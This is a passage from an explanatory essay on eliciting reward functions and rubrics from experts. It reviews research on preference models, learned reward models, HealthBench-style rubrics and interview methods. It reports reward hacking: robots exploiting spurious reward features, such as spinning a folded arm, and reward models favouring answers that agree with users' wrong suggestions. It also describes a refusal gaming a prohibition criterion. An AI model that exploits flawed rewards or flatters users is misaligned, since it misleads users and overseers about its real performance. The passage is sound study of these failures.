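Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, compared the two assumptions. They proved that an unlimited supply of choices based on regret is enough to identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas the model based on sums lacks this guarantee in several contexts. The regret model also predicted real people's preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that matched those preferences more closely. In these tests, the outcome of each action was certain.

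When chance affects the outcome, the question "Which trip was better?" doesn't specify whether to judge the decision or the result. In another version of the driving game, a tunnel sends the vehicle to a random exit, and one exit has a sheep and a 50-point penalty. If the vehicle takes the tunnel and comes out in a good place, a judge might reward it for the result or mark it down for taking the risk. A dispatcher faces the same ambiguity when comparing a cautious trip with one where the driver took an icy short cut and arrived safely.

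Instead of looking for a better model of people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model. They tested three methods:

- Showing participants the sum or the regret for each clip brought their choices close to the chosen model. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.
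- Training participants to judge by the chosen model also worked well. But in a follow-up, participants who had to apply their training to a new task did not conform to one of the models, possibly because they were tired.
- Changing only the wording of the question helped too, but the effect was statistically significant only for particular models in particular settings.

The wording is the easiest thing for a designer to change, but its effects were the least dependable. This mostly matters for long tasks, because most preference training of language models compares single answers, and these models of preference differ little in that case.

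### A flexible model fitted to few comparisons

When experts believe that everything interacts, a designer may be tempted to use a neural network, which can represent almost any interaction. The dispatcher then doesn't have to explain a complicated rule, but the program needs enough comparisons to learn one.

Each comparison supplies little information. A program that assumes nothing about how ten yes-or-no inputs combine would need at least about 8,770 comparisons to rank all 1,024 possible cases, even if the expert never contradicted themselves. An additive model needs far fewer.

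Even a lot of data may not be enough for a flexible model. In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained robots on the learned rewards and on the true ones.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
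| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On the reaching task, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the robot that usually failed and 3.4 for the one that usually succeeded, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. The reward functions ranked familiar trajectories well, but the robots found unfamiliar ones that scored high but had low true value. Larger networks did not reliably help.

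The data were also less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. There are exactly 52,326 ways to pair up 324 trajectories, so the robots' creators may have got their tens of thousands of labels from only a few hundred examples of behaviour. A courier firm could similarly ask a dispatcher for thousands of comparisons without including one trip through an unfamiliar district.

Noise in the comparisons made the problem worse, and testing the learned rewards on new comparisons did not reveal it. When the simulated judge chose with exactly the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the learned rewards predicted new comparisons at least as well as those learned from perfect labels, but the resulting robots performed far worse.

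The scratching task shows that words can still be useful. To count as a scratch, a movement had to touch the right place, move a minimum distance from the last point of contact, and not press too hard. The network had all the information it needed to work out whether a movement counted, but adding comparisons, enlarging the network and using perfect labels did not produce a robot that could scratch. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added a ready-made input recording whether a scratch had happened. An expert could probably have named that input in a minute. This fits Dawes's conclusion that people are good at choosing inputs and bad at combining them.

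### Rewarding what merely accompanies success

A program can also give weight to a spurious feature, which is something that happens to accompany good outcomes. In the reaching task, trajectories with fast-moving joints had slightly higher true rewards on average. The learned reward therefore rose slightly with joint speed, and the robot accumulated a lot of this reward by folding its arm and spinning. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically.

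Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the problem came from a relevant input, the signed distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth. Most of the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reduce this distance. The distance becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The labels came from the true reward function, so human bias did not cause these errors.

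These experiments used small networks and are several years old, but spurious features persist in much larger reward models for language. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, including one that ranked first on a standard leaderboard. They used questions with known answers to separate style from correctness.

All five models gave wrong answers higher scores when the answers were stated directly than when they included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. The models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a model had otherwise got right, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

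The results for length were more mixed, and they show that trying to remove a model's bias towards a spurious feature can create a bias against it. The oldest model favoured long answers, whereas several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so heavily that they scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases involving length and doubt by removing the corresponding direction from the model's internal representation of an answer. For the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Overall accuracy on that test, averaged across all five models, barely changed. The technique failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects such as reducing agreement with right ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues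 that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto others, and that corrections for length are most likely to interact with flattery and expressed confidence.

Other recent tests set style against quality more generally. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance on the hard setting of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the better answer has the plainer style. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses this setting along with tests for seven superficial qualities, including length, authoritative tone and assertiveness.

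In comparisons of language models' answers, people's judgements may themselves cause some of the failures. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, longer answers are over-represented among those people chose, and length strongly influences votes in public comparisons of chatbots. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, but if voters partly reward length for its own sake, a reward model that favours long answers has learned their preferences correctly. Removing its preference for length would then mean overruling the people whose judgements were supposed to define the goal.

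### Comparing imaginary trajectories

Most of these problems depend on which trajectories people compare. Collecting a wide range of trajectories can be slow or dangerous. For example, no one should give a patient the wrong dose of insulin so that a doctor can rate it as worse. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes a method called EARS that uses imaginary trajectories instead.

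In the first stage, a language model (Gemini 3) plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator in a scripted conversation. It lists possible objectives, drops those it can't measure with the available data, and writes a short program to compute each of the rest. It also guesses the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over a trajectory.

In the second stage, the method generates trajectories by choosing a total for each feature at random within its range. From many candidate pairs, it selects one whose order is still uncertain after the earlier answers. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. For a courier firm, a pair might be "30 minutes with four hard brakings" and "36 minutes with none". After 1,000 or 2,000 answers, the method fits a weight to each feature, and the reward function is the weighted sum of the features.

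Because the pairs are invented, the method can vary hard braking even if no driver in the records ever braked hard. But it can't vary an input that nobody listed in the first stage, so omissions remain possible.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two true reward functions. For insulin, one put health first, and the other minimised financial cost as long as the patient survived. The researchers scored each learned reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a rank correlation between the learned reward's ordering of 500 simulated trajectories and the true reward's ordering. The score runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

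For comparison, they asked Gemini to write a reward function directly, with one of three amounts of guidance:

- no description of the goal, only the task and the available data;
- a realistic description, of the kind a careful person might write;
- a very detailed description, which a language model wrote after reading the code of the true reward function.

The very detailed description often produced a reward function no better than the one produced with no description. For the insulin reward that put health first, the scores were 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the very detailed one. Each score is an average of three runs, and the differences are well within the margin of error. In each of the three tasks, the very detailed description failed for one of the two true rewards.

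It worked better for the other rewards. It scored 0.84 for the insulin reward based on cost and a perfect 1.00 for a traffic reward equal to the average speed of all vehicles, compared with 0.67 for that traffic reward with no description.

The researchers then gave the same very detailed descriptions to a language model that answered the comparisons for EARS.

| True reward function | Written directly from the description | EARS, using the same description |
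|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: illness, strictness and stability | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health first | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost first | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The remaining pandemic reward also penalised tightening the rules when infections were low. EARS scored only 0.32 on it, though writing the reward directly did worse. With the realistic descriptions, EARS again did better than writing the reward directly in most cases, but worse on the traffic reward that combined speed, distance and smoothness.

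One reason for the low scores may be that the descriptions name the reward's inputs but leave out part of how the reward depends on them. The description of the harder pandemic reward gives precise trade-offs between its terms, but says only that tightening is bad when infections are "very low". The true function has a cut-off at 0.5% of the population and a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall. The traffic description mentions a minimum safe gap without saying that it is one second. The dispatcher who forgot the deadline made a similar omission.

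That can't be the whole explanation, because comparisons based on the same words raised the insulin score from 0.21 to 0.84. The description evidently helped the language model more when it judged cases than when it wrote a formula. Fischhoff suspected that human experts are also better at dealing with cases than at summarising them, but this experiment couldn't test that because it included no human experts.

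In another version, the answers to 2,000 comparisons came from the true reward function, with some random noise. EARS then scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin rewards, and 0.90 on average speed. It needed no more answers than methods that learned from actual trajectories from the simulator, and often fewer. When the researchers skipped the first stage, which produces the short list of features, and used the raw data instead, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

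These last results probably overstate how well the method works. The true reward functions can't score an imaginary trajectory directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the true ordering of 500 trajectories and used it to answer the comparisons. They then scored EARS on the same 500 trajectories. The version that uses a language model as the judge doesn't have this problem.

A high score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The reaching robot's reward function ordered 96.6% of new pairs correctly, equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.93 if there are no ties, yet the robot failed nine times out of ten. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the coefficient is a strong measure when the trajectories are varied enough, but they trained no agents on the learned rewards because of the computation required.

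Most importantly, no people took part in the study. Language models supplied the features, wrote the descriptions and answered many of the comparisons, and a formula answered the rest. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can fail to turn a detailed description into a reward function, but it provides little evidence about what a doctor would leave out of the description, or whether a doctor could sensibly compare two imaginary patients with combinations of readings that could never occur. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that a study with domain experts is needed to find out.

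### Preferences that people form while answering

Asking for comparisons, like asking open questions, assumes that the expert already has an evaluation to report. Slovic, who studied the stockbrokers, argued instead in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, so the answer depends partly on the question.

Suppose a dispatcher chooses a 30-minute route with a $6 toll over a free 40-minute route. The choice implies that saving ten minutes is worth at least $6. But when asked directly, the dispatcher says that a $6 toll is worth paying only to save 15 minutes or more. One answer could be a mistake. However, if the dispatcher had never weighed tolls against minutes before, there may be no earlier preference to compare either answer with.

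The driving-game experiments give some support to this view. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's choices through training and, in some settings, through the wording of the question, even though the points for moves, coins and goals stayed the same. They also cite evidence that people override their own judgements when they believe their answers will train a system. They conclude that such judgements are more like survey responses than observations of stable preferences. Still, these findings show only that the method of asking affects what people express, and people could have fairly stable preferences despite this.

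Comparisons can also hide the fact that an expert has no preference. If the dispatcher has no view about two routes and picks one at random, the Bradley-Terry model treats the routes as equally good. An open question lets the dispatcher say "I don't know", although Fischhoff warned that questioners find this answer hard to accept.

The problem is less serious when the expert's answer can be checked against something other than opinion. A doctor's preference between two insulin doses may depend on how somebody asks, but it can be checked against the patient's blood sugar. A courier firm has no similar measurement for how many minutes of delay are worth one hard braking. If the dispatcher's choices imply a different trade-off from the dispatcher's stated weights, collecting more answers of either kind may not resolve the disagreement, and the firm will have to decide which trade-off it wants.

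## Do expert-written rubrics for language models repeat the failures?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer. AI developers use rubrics to test and train language models on tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Writing a rubric, like answering an open question, requires experts to put into words what matters. But each rubric usually covers a single request, so a physician doesn't have to summarise good medical advice in general. If Fischhoff was right that experts deal with their subject one case at a time, this should make rubrics easier to write.

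### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot what to take for a sore knee. A physician writes three criteria for the answer but forgets a fourth, a warning against ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. Answer 1 recommends ibuprofen and meets all three written criteria. Answer 2 recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen, but doesn't say when to see a doctor.

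| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a painkiller sold without a prescription | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the maximum daily dose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score on the written rubric** | 10 | 10 (1.00) | 8 (0.80) |
| Warns against ibuprofen (forgotten) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Score on the complete rubric** | 18 | 10 (0.56) | 16 (0.89) |

The missing criterion reverses the ranking. The numbers in brackets follow a formula from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*:

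reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria each answer meets. In training, the first model writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Training on the physician's three criteria would push the model towards recommending ibuprofen.

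Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same for science. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers tried both the formula with fixed weights and a grader that saw the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second method did best. Its results were up to 31% better on a medical test and 7% better on a multiple-choice science test, in relative terms, than those from a grader that scored from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics for individual questions.

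Language models wrote these training rubrics, mostly from reference answers, so the results show that rubrics can work as rewards but give little evidence of how well experts write them. A smaller experiment did include rubrics written by physicians. Its models were trained on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the training used | Score on HealthBench |
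|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Grader's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones did about equally well, but the test scored answers against physicians' criteria. If physicians tend to leave the same things out of every rubric, a model that learned to ignore those things would lose no points.

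Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning steps even when the answer is correct.

### How experts write and check the criteria

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 conversations with rubrics that physicians created. A later, smaller set, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, which physicians wrote and vetted. A conversation's score is the points earned divided by the maximum available, much as in the warfarin example, although some criteria subtract points.

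*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, gives its experts stricter instructions. Each criterion must be a true-or-false statement about one thing, with a weight from −10 to 10. Together the criteria should cover every aspect of a perfect response without repeating each other. A second expert then marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria.

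The grader may also make mistakes. In HealthBench Professional, language models agree closely about whether an answer meets a criterion, but they could share the same mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues tested graders against physicians' judgements, using pairs of answers to about 3,000 HealthBench questions. A practitioner had approved one answer in each pair, and the researchers had deliberately altered the other. Graders of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and small graders improved most. But deliberate alterations may be easier to spot than the differences between two ordinary answers.

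### Criteria that are missing

The students who listed their own objectives left out about half of what they later recognised. No study here similarly compares the criteria physicians write unaided with those they recognise on a longer list. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used language models to look for defects in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged the rubric as lacking a criterion implied by the prompt in 97.7% of conversations, and a majority vote of five models did so in 89.1%.

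These figures are less reliable than they look, because no human checked them and the models often flagged different criteria as defective. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of defect.

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 60 rubrics written by human experts and made 480 damaged copies, each with one known type of defect. They then asked a language model to name the defect in each rubric, or to say that there was none. The model was right 56.7% of the time, and it judged only 18% of the originals to be sound. Some originals may have had real defects, but the model was probably too quick to find fault.

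A model reviewer can also overlook missing criteria. If it hasn't learned that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, it won't report that the physician's rubric leaves this out. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 89.1%, and that figure doesn't measure how many of the missing criteria would have changed a score.

PRBench's check by a second expert doesn't show that its rubrics are complete either, because an expert can agree with every criterion on a list without noticing what is missing. When Aich and colleagues deleted half of each rubric's criteria, the average rating of how essential the remaining ones were did not change significantly. The garage mechanics had similar trouble noticing what was missing from the fault tree, whose remaining branches all looked reasonable.

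An expert's wording of a criterion can create a different gap. Suppose the physician adds "does not recommend ibuprofen" for 8 points instead of asking for a warning. A chatbot that replies only "I can't help with that" earns 8 of the 18 points. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for refining rubrics, looks for such criteria and, where possible, replaces them with criteria for what the answer should do. It keeps prohibitions that are necessary for safety.

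### How the criteria combine

Many rubrics add up points, but a single criterion can contain an interaction. Under "Gives at least one of the following", a response earns full points for one item and nothing more for a second. Under "Gives all of the following", it earns nothing unless every item is present. The table shows the points for a 10-point criterion with two items.

| Items in the answer | "At least one of" | "All of" | Two separate criteria |
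|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Whether two items should be separate criteria or a single "at least one of" criterion depends on the items. If either of two drugs would treat an infection, naming both adds little, so separate criteria would be too simple. But a patient needs to know about both of two unrelated warning signs, and "at least one of" would add an interaction between them that the physician may not have intended.

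Dixit and Hosseini tested how much this choice matters. They split the combined criteria in HealthBench Professional into separate ones, divided the points equally, and had the same graders score the same answers again. Across six language models and two graders, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points out of 100, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 1.3 to 2.7. On the conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, one model's score fell by 15.9 points with a different grader. The models' ranking did not change.

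The two scores moved in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the structure of the criteria caused the change, since a grader that had merely become stricter would have lowered both. This doesn't show which structure is better. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be exactly what the physician meant, and that only clinicians can decide.

The stable ranking is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, because training compares answers to the same question. Under "at least one of", an answer with one warning sign gets the same reward as an answer with both, so the reward doesn't teach the model to give both. Dixit and Hosseini did not train any models on the two versions.

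Adding up points causes another problem when one mistake should override everything else. Suppose the physician thinks that recommending ibuprofen to this patient makes an answer worthless. With the warning worth 8 points, answer 1 still scores 0.56. Raising the warning to 90 points lowers its score to 0.10, but an answer that gives the warning and nothing else now scores 0.90. A 10-point penalty for recommending ibuprofen works better here, because it cancels the points answer 1 gets from the original three criteria. In a longer rubric, the answer could make up those points on other criteria.

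Aich and colleagues calculated that, on average across the 60 expert rubrics, an answer could fail the core criterion with the smallest weight, meet all the others, and keep 95% of the score. This doesn't prove that the rubrics were too simple, since any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria would give the same figure. To find out, someone would have to ask the experts which failures should cap the score, and neither study did.

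### Criteria that don't belong, and wrong weights

GPT-5.4 most often labeled individual criteria "misaligned or rigid", meaning that a criterion grades the wrong thing, rests on a false assumption, or demands more than the prompt asks for or reasonably implies. It applied this label to 65.4% of the physicians' criteria, and a majority of five models applied it to 55.9%. If these figures were right, more than half of the criteria would contain something that shouldn't affect the score.

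There are two reasons to doubt them. First, in the test on damaged rubrics, the reviewing model overused the label "misaligned" and was right only a third of the times it applied it. Second, physicians are useful partly because they ask for things the patient didn't think to request. The user with the sore knee didn't ask for a warning about ibuprofen. A reviewer that reads the prompt too literally could call the criterion requiring that warning rigid, although it is the most important one.

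Redundant criteria are easier to recognise. Aich and colleagues invent an essay rubric that awards 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "writing is easy to understand". A clear essay gets 15 points for one quality, just as a courier's program counts the same delay twice when it includes a penalty for turns. PRBench tells its experts to avoid such repeats. Contradictory criteria are harder to assess because the lists of defects in these two studies have no category for them.

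The weights can also be wrong, even when every criterion belongs in the rubric. Aich and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to simulate a panel of five specialists judging which criteria were essential, then compared those judgements with the points experts had assigned. The average correlation was only about 0.2. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that could be compared, the experts tended to give more points to criteria the simulated panel judged less essential. This resembles the case of the brokers whose stated weights matched their judgements poorly, but here it shows only that experts and a language model disagree about importance, and the experts may be right.

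Vague wording adds another uncertainty. GPT-5.4 classified 40.7% of the physicians' criteria as subjective because they used words such as "clear" or "appropriate" without defining what would count, while the majority vote classified 16.4% as subjective. A physician who writes a vague criterion may still have exactly the right input in mind, so vagueness is not one of the four failures. But the grader has to guess what the physician meant, and the model learns from that guess.

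### What experts notice only when they see answers

All of this assumes that experts know their criteria before they read any answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues questioned this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of industry practitioners evaluating language model outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them work out their criteria. The paper calls this "criteria drift".

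*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes a milder case. Developers on a university team were building a chatbot to advise teachers, and they drafted grading criteria from published advice on good practice. They then held three workshops, each with two teaching experts, who made the criteria more descriptive. When the experts saw the chatbot's answers next to an automated grader's scores, they disagreed with some of them. The experts tried to fix this by clarifying the criteria's wording, adjusting the scales and adding context.

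The changes remained small, which the study attributes to nobody being able to rerun the grader during the workshop to see what an edit did. Starting from somebody else's draft may also have narrowed what the experts considered, and some found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot. Or the draft may already have been fairly good.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. Ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They read a language model's answers, commented freely on what was wrong, and then went through a checklist of error types. The table shows how many experts reported each error at each stage.

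| Error in the answer | Commenting freely | Using the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Is too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| Invents details of a citation | 1 | 8 |

Without help, everybody noticed misinterpretations, but only one person noticed invented citation details, after seeing a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight did, according to the table, although the text names only five. The participants had written the papers, so they knew enough to spot a false reference. Looking a second time may partly explain why they found more, but it wouldn't explain why the extra discoveries were concentrated in citations.

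If these experts had written a rubric from their free comments, most would have left out accurate citations. The checklist helped them read the answers, but it had gaps too. Two domain experts and a developer had based it on 68 earlier answers, and while reading answers the ten new experts found three kinds of invention that it didn't cover: false equations, technical details and background knowledge.

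*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains why several different answers can reveal more than one. In its invented example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One program enters formulas, while another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both full marks, although the second spreadsheet will be wrong as soon as somebody changes a figure. Comparing the two spreadsheets makes it obvious that the rubric has omitted something, which is easy to overlook when reading the rubric alone.

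Their system can compare attempts in this way and revise the rubric. In the main test on spreadsheet tasks, though, it worked from one attempt at a time. Its rubrics passed 29.5% of 312 wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a language model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. Comparing attempts can't explain that difference, which more likely arose because the system had a more detailed prompt and could see how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original.

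Hasanbeig and colleagues also revised rubrics using attempts from three different language models. This exposed faults in 20 rubrics that the system had accepted after seeing a single attempt. Automated reviewers checked 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements and four harmful. No human experts wrote rubrics for either test.

Comparing answers can't reveal a requirement that every answer fails in the same way. Some revisions made a rubric worse because they accepted a mistake that all three models had made. A criterion that every answer meets is also easy to misjudge. The developers of the teaching chatbot suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most answers got a perfect score on it. Hasanbeig and colleagues warn against deleting a criterion for that reason alone, because every answer may happen to satisfy a safety requirement. The warning about ibuprofen, for example,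 still belongs in the rubric even if none of the sampled answers recommends the drug.

### The advantages of an explicit list

Faults in a rubric are much easier to find and correct than faults in a reward model trained on preferences. Fein and colleagues had to alter such a model's internal representation of an answer to reduce its bias towards long answers, whereas somebody who finds a bad criterion in a rubric can simply delete it. Dixit and Hosseini could measure the effect of combined criteria only because they could change just those criteria and grade the same answers again.

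Different people can also correct different parts of a rubric. A physician who doesn't know how the training works can object to a missing warning, and a developer who knows no medicine can see that "clear and appropriate" is too vague to guide the grader much. In the warfarin example, adding the warning to the rubric changes the scores from 1.00 and 0.80 to 0.56 and 0.89, and requires no new comparisons.

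But the correction applies only to that rubric. If physicians often forget to mention drug interactions, somebody has to find every conversation in which one matters and add a criterion to its rubric. A general rule such as "warns about relevant drug interactions" could go into every rubric, but the grader would then need to know which interactions are relevant, which is what the physician was supposed to specify.

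## Which ways of asking get better answers?

A physician who forgets drug interactions in one rubric may well forget them in the next, so it would help to ask in a way that brings them out the first time. Such omissions may come from relying on a single unprompted answer rather than from asking an open question. The students whom Bond and colleagues studied each wrote one list, and nobody asked them follow-up questions before they saw the master list.

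### Following up an open answer

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes. It wrote each question after reading the answers so far, a method they call generative active task elicitation. Some participants got open questions, such as which hobbies they enjoyed and why. Others got yes-or-no questions or were asked to judge made-up edge cases, such as an odd-looking email address. A comparison group spent up to five minutes writing a description of what they wanted.

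Afterwards, the participants judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what they had said. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual judgement. The 388 participants were mostly lay people from a recruitment website, with some computer science students for the email task. Each method had between 19 and 31 participants per task.

| Task | Interviews compared with knowing nothing about the person | Interviews compared with other methods |
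|---|---|---|
| Which articles to read | All three kinds of question helped significantly | Significant gains, with open questions doing especially well against labelling real articles |
| When it is acceptable to steal bread | All three kinds helped significantly | No significant difference from written descriptions |
| Which strings look like email addresses | Only edge cases helped significantly | Some significant gains over written descriptions |

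Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions in all three tasks, though the difference was not significant in the bread task. Open questions and edge cases gave less consistent results. By the paper's count, interviews beat descriptions in six of ten comparisons of final accuracy, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. The gains were smaller, particularly for open questions, on a measure that ignored how confident the predictions were.

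The written description was also an answer to an open question, since the instructions asked people to explain all the details of their preferences. But these people got no follow-up questions. For the article task, by contrast, GPT-4 had instructions not to assume that any answer was complete and to keep probing for other interests. The results suggest that much of the trouble comes from stopping after one answer. The comparison isn't a clean test of this, because the groups also differed in whether they chatted or wrote a paragraph.

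People who wrote descriptions did not realise how much they had left out. They rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 out of 7 for articles, but only 3.9 after judging the new cases. For the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. In the email task, predictions based on the descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A follow-up question about other endings would probably have exposed the contradiction.

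Follow-up questions mainly help people mention things they would otherwise leave out. Asking about edge cases can also reveal a threshold, for instance if a dispatcher accepts a 34-minute trip and rejects a 36-minute one. But the questions were limited to topics GPT-4 could generate, so they might cover tolls and miss a rough road that only local drivers know. In addition, participants were describing their own tastes and moral views, and nobody turned their answers into a reward function.

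### Choosing the next question

GPT-4 picked its questions by following a general instruction to be informative. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) proposes choosing them by how well they separate the possible specifications of a task. Suppose eight equally likely specifications still fit everything the dispatcher has said. A question that splits them four and four leaves four, while one that splits them seven and one leaves an average of (7 × 7 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 6.25. Treating the specifications as equally likely also stops the model from asking only about the one it finds most plausible. But if none of the eight includes hard braking, choosing among them will not add it.

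Open answers seem to contain more information than comparisons, but in a form that is harder to use. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), open questions led to much better predictions than pairwise comparisons when a language model made the predictions. An explicit statistical model of the person's preferences improved predictions even more, but it could not use open answers and needed a list of features before the questioning began. A designer could use open questions to build that list and comparisons to set the weight of each feature.

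Newer models rarely ask clarifying questions unless told to. According to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), four open-source models asked for clarification on 0.8% to 2.0% of vague requests, and three closed frontier models on 1.6% to 8.8%. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Models asked more often when instructed to, but their questions did not become more efficient.

Models ask better questions after being trained to ask them. *STaR-GATE* (2024) repeatedly trained a model on its own useful questions, and each round made the ideal response more likely. The training method in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* also improved the questions, and the trained model asked about only 5.2% of requests that were already complete. An expert who types an incomplete description into an ordinary chatbot should still expect it to fill the gaps with guesses.

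### Helping people lengthen their lists

Some prompts can help people list more objectives even if the interviewer knows nothing about the subject. In their 2010 follow-up, Bond and colleagues first looked at why lists are incomplete. They asked 94 students to write down what mattered in choosing a poster for their room, showed them 36 possible objectives, and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 usable explanations, 49% were that the student had thought too narrowly, 36% that they hadn't thought deeply enough, and only 6% that they couldn't put their objectives into words.

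People can be wrong about the causes of their own thinking, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but research on memory supports the same conclusion. People tend to recall related items together, and moving to another group of items takes effort. Naming a group can help them recall what is in it. People can also remember more than they think. In a 1966 experiment, participants who got stuck recalling a list of 36 words remembered additional words when the researcher simply asked them to start again.

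Bond and colleagues then tested several aids in three experiments:

- giving people sample objectives;
- giving them category names under which to organise their own;
- challenging them to do better, with or without a warning that important objectives were missing.

Category names and the challenge with a warning both led people to list more objectives without lowering their quality. The other aids helped less, which is a little surprising for the sample objectives, since they ought to bring related ones to mind. The benefit of the warning makes sense if people otherwise believe their lists are complete, as the participants who wrote descriptions for Li and colleagues mostly did.

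An interviewer could ask the dispatcher separately about the customer, the driver, the van, the firm's costs and other road users. The interviewer could then say that something important is probably still missing and ask for five more items. Bond and colleagues suggest that asking for a specific, substantial number of items may work best.

These aids address only omissions, and they may add inputs that don't matter. A dispatcher who has run out of ideas after three items may offer "avoid turns" as the fourth, so a longer list needs some way of removing irrelevant items. The categories can also have gaps. The experiments studied people's own decisions, so professionals describing a task for a machine might respond differently.

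### Asking why

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, by Shi and Knox, describes one way of asking. The designer lists the objectives as completely as possible and asks why each one matters. If the answer is another objective, the designer asks why that one matters, and continues until the answers are ends that people want for their own sake. The designer then finds something measurable for each end. The paper gives these examples for a car journey.

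| First answer | End | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
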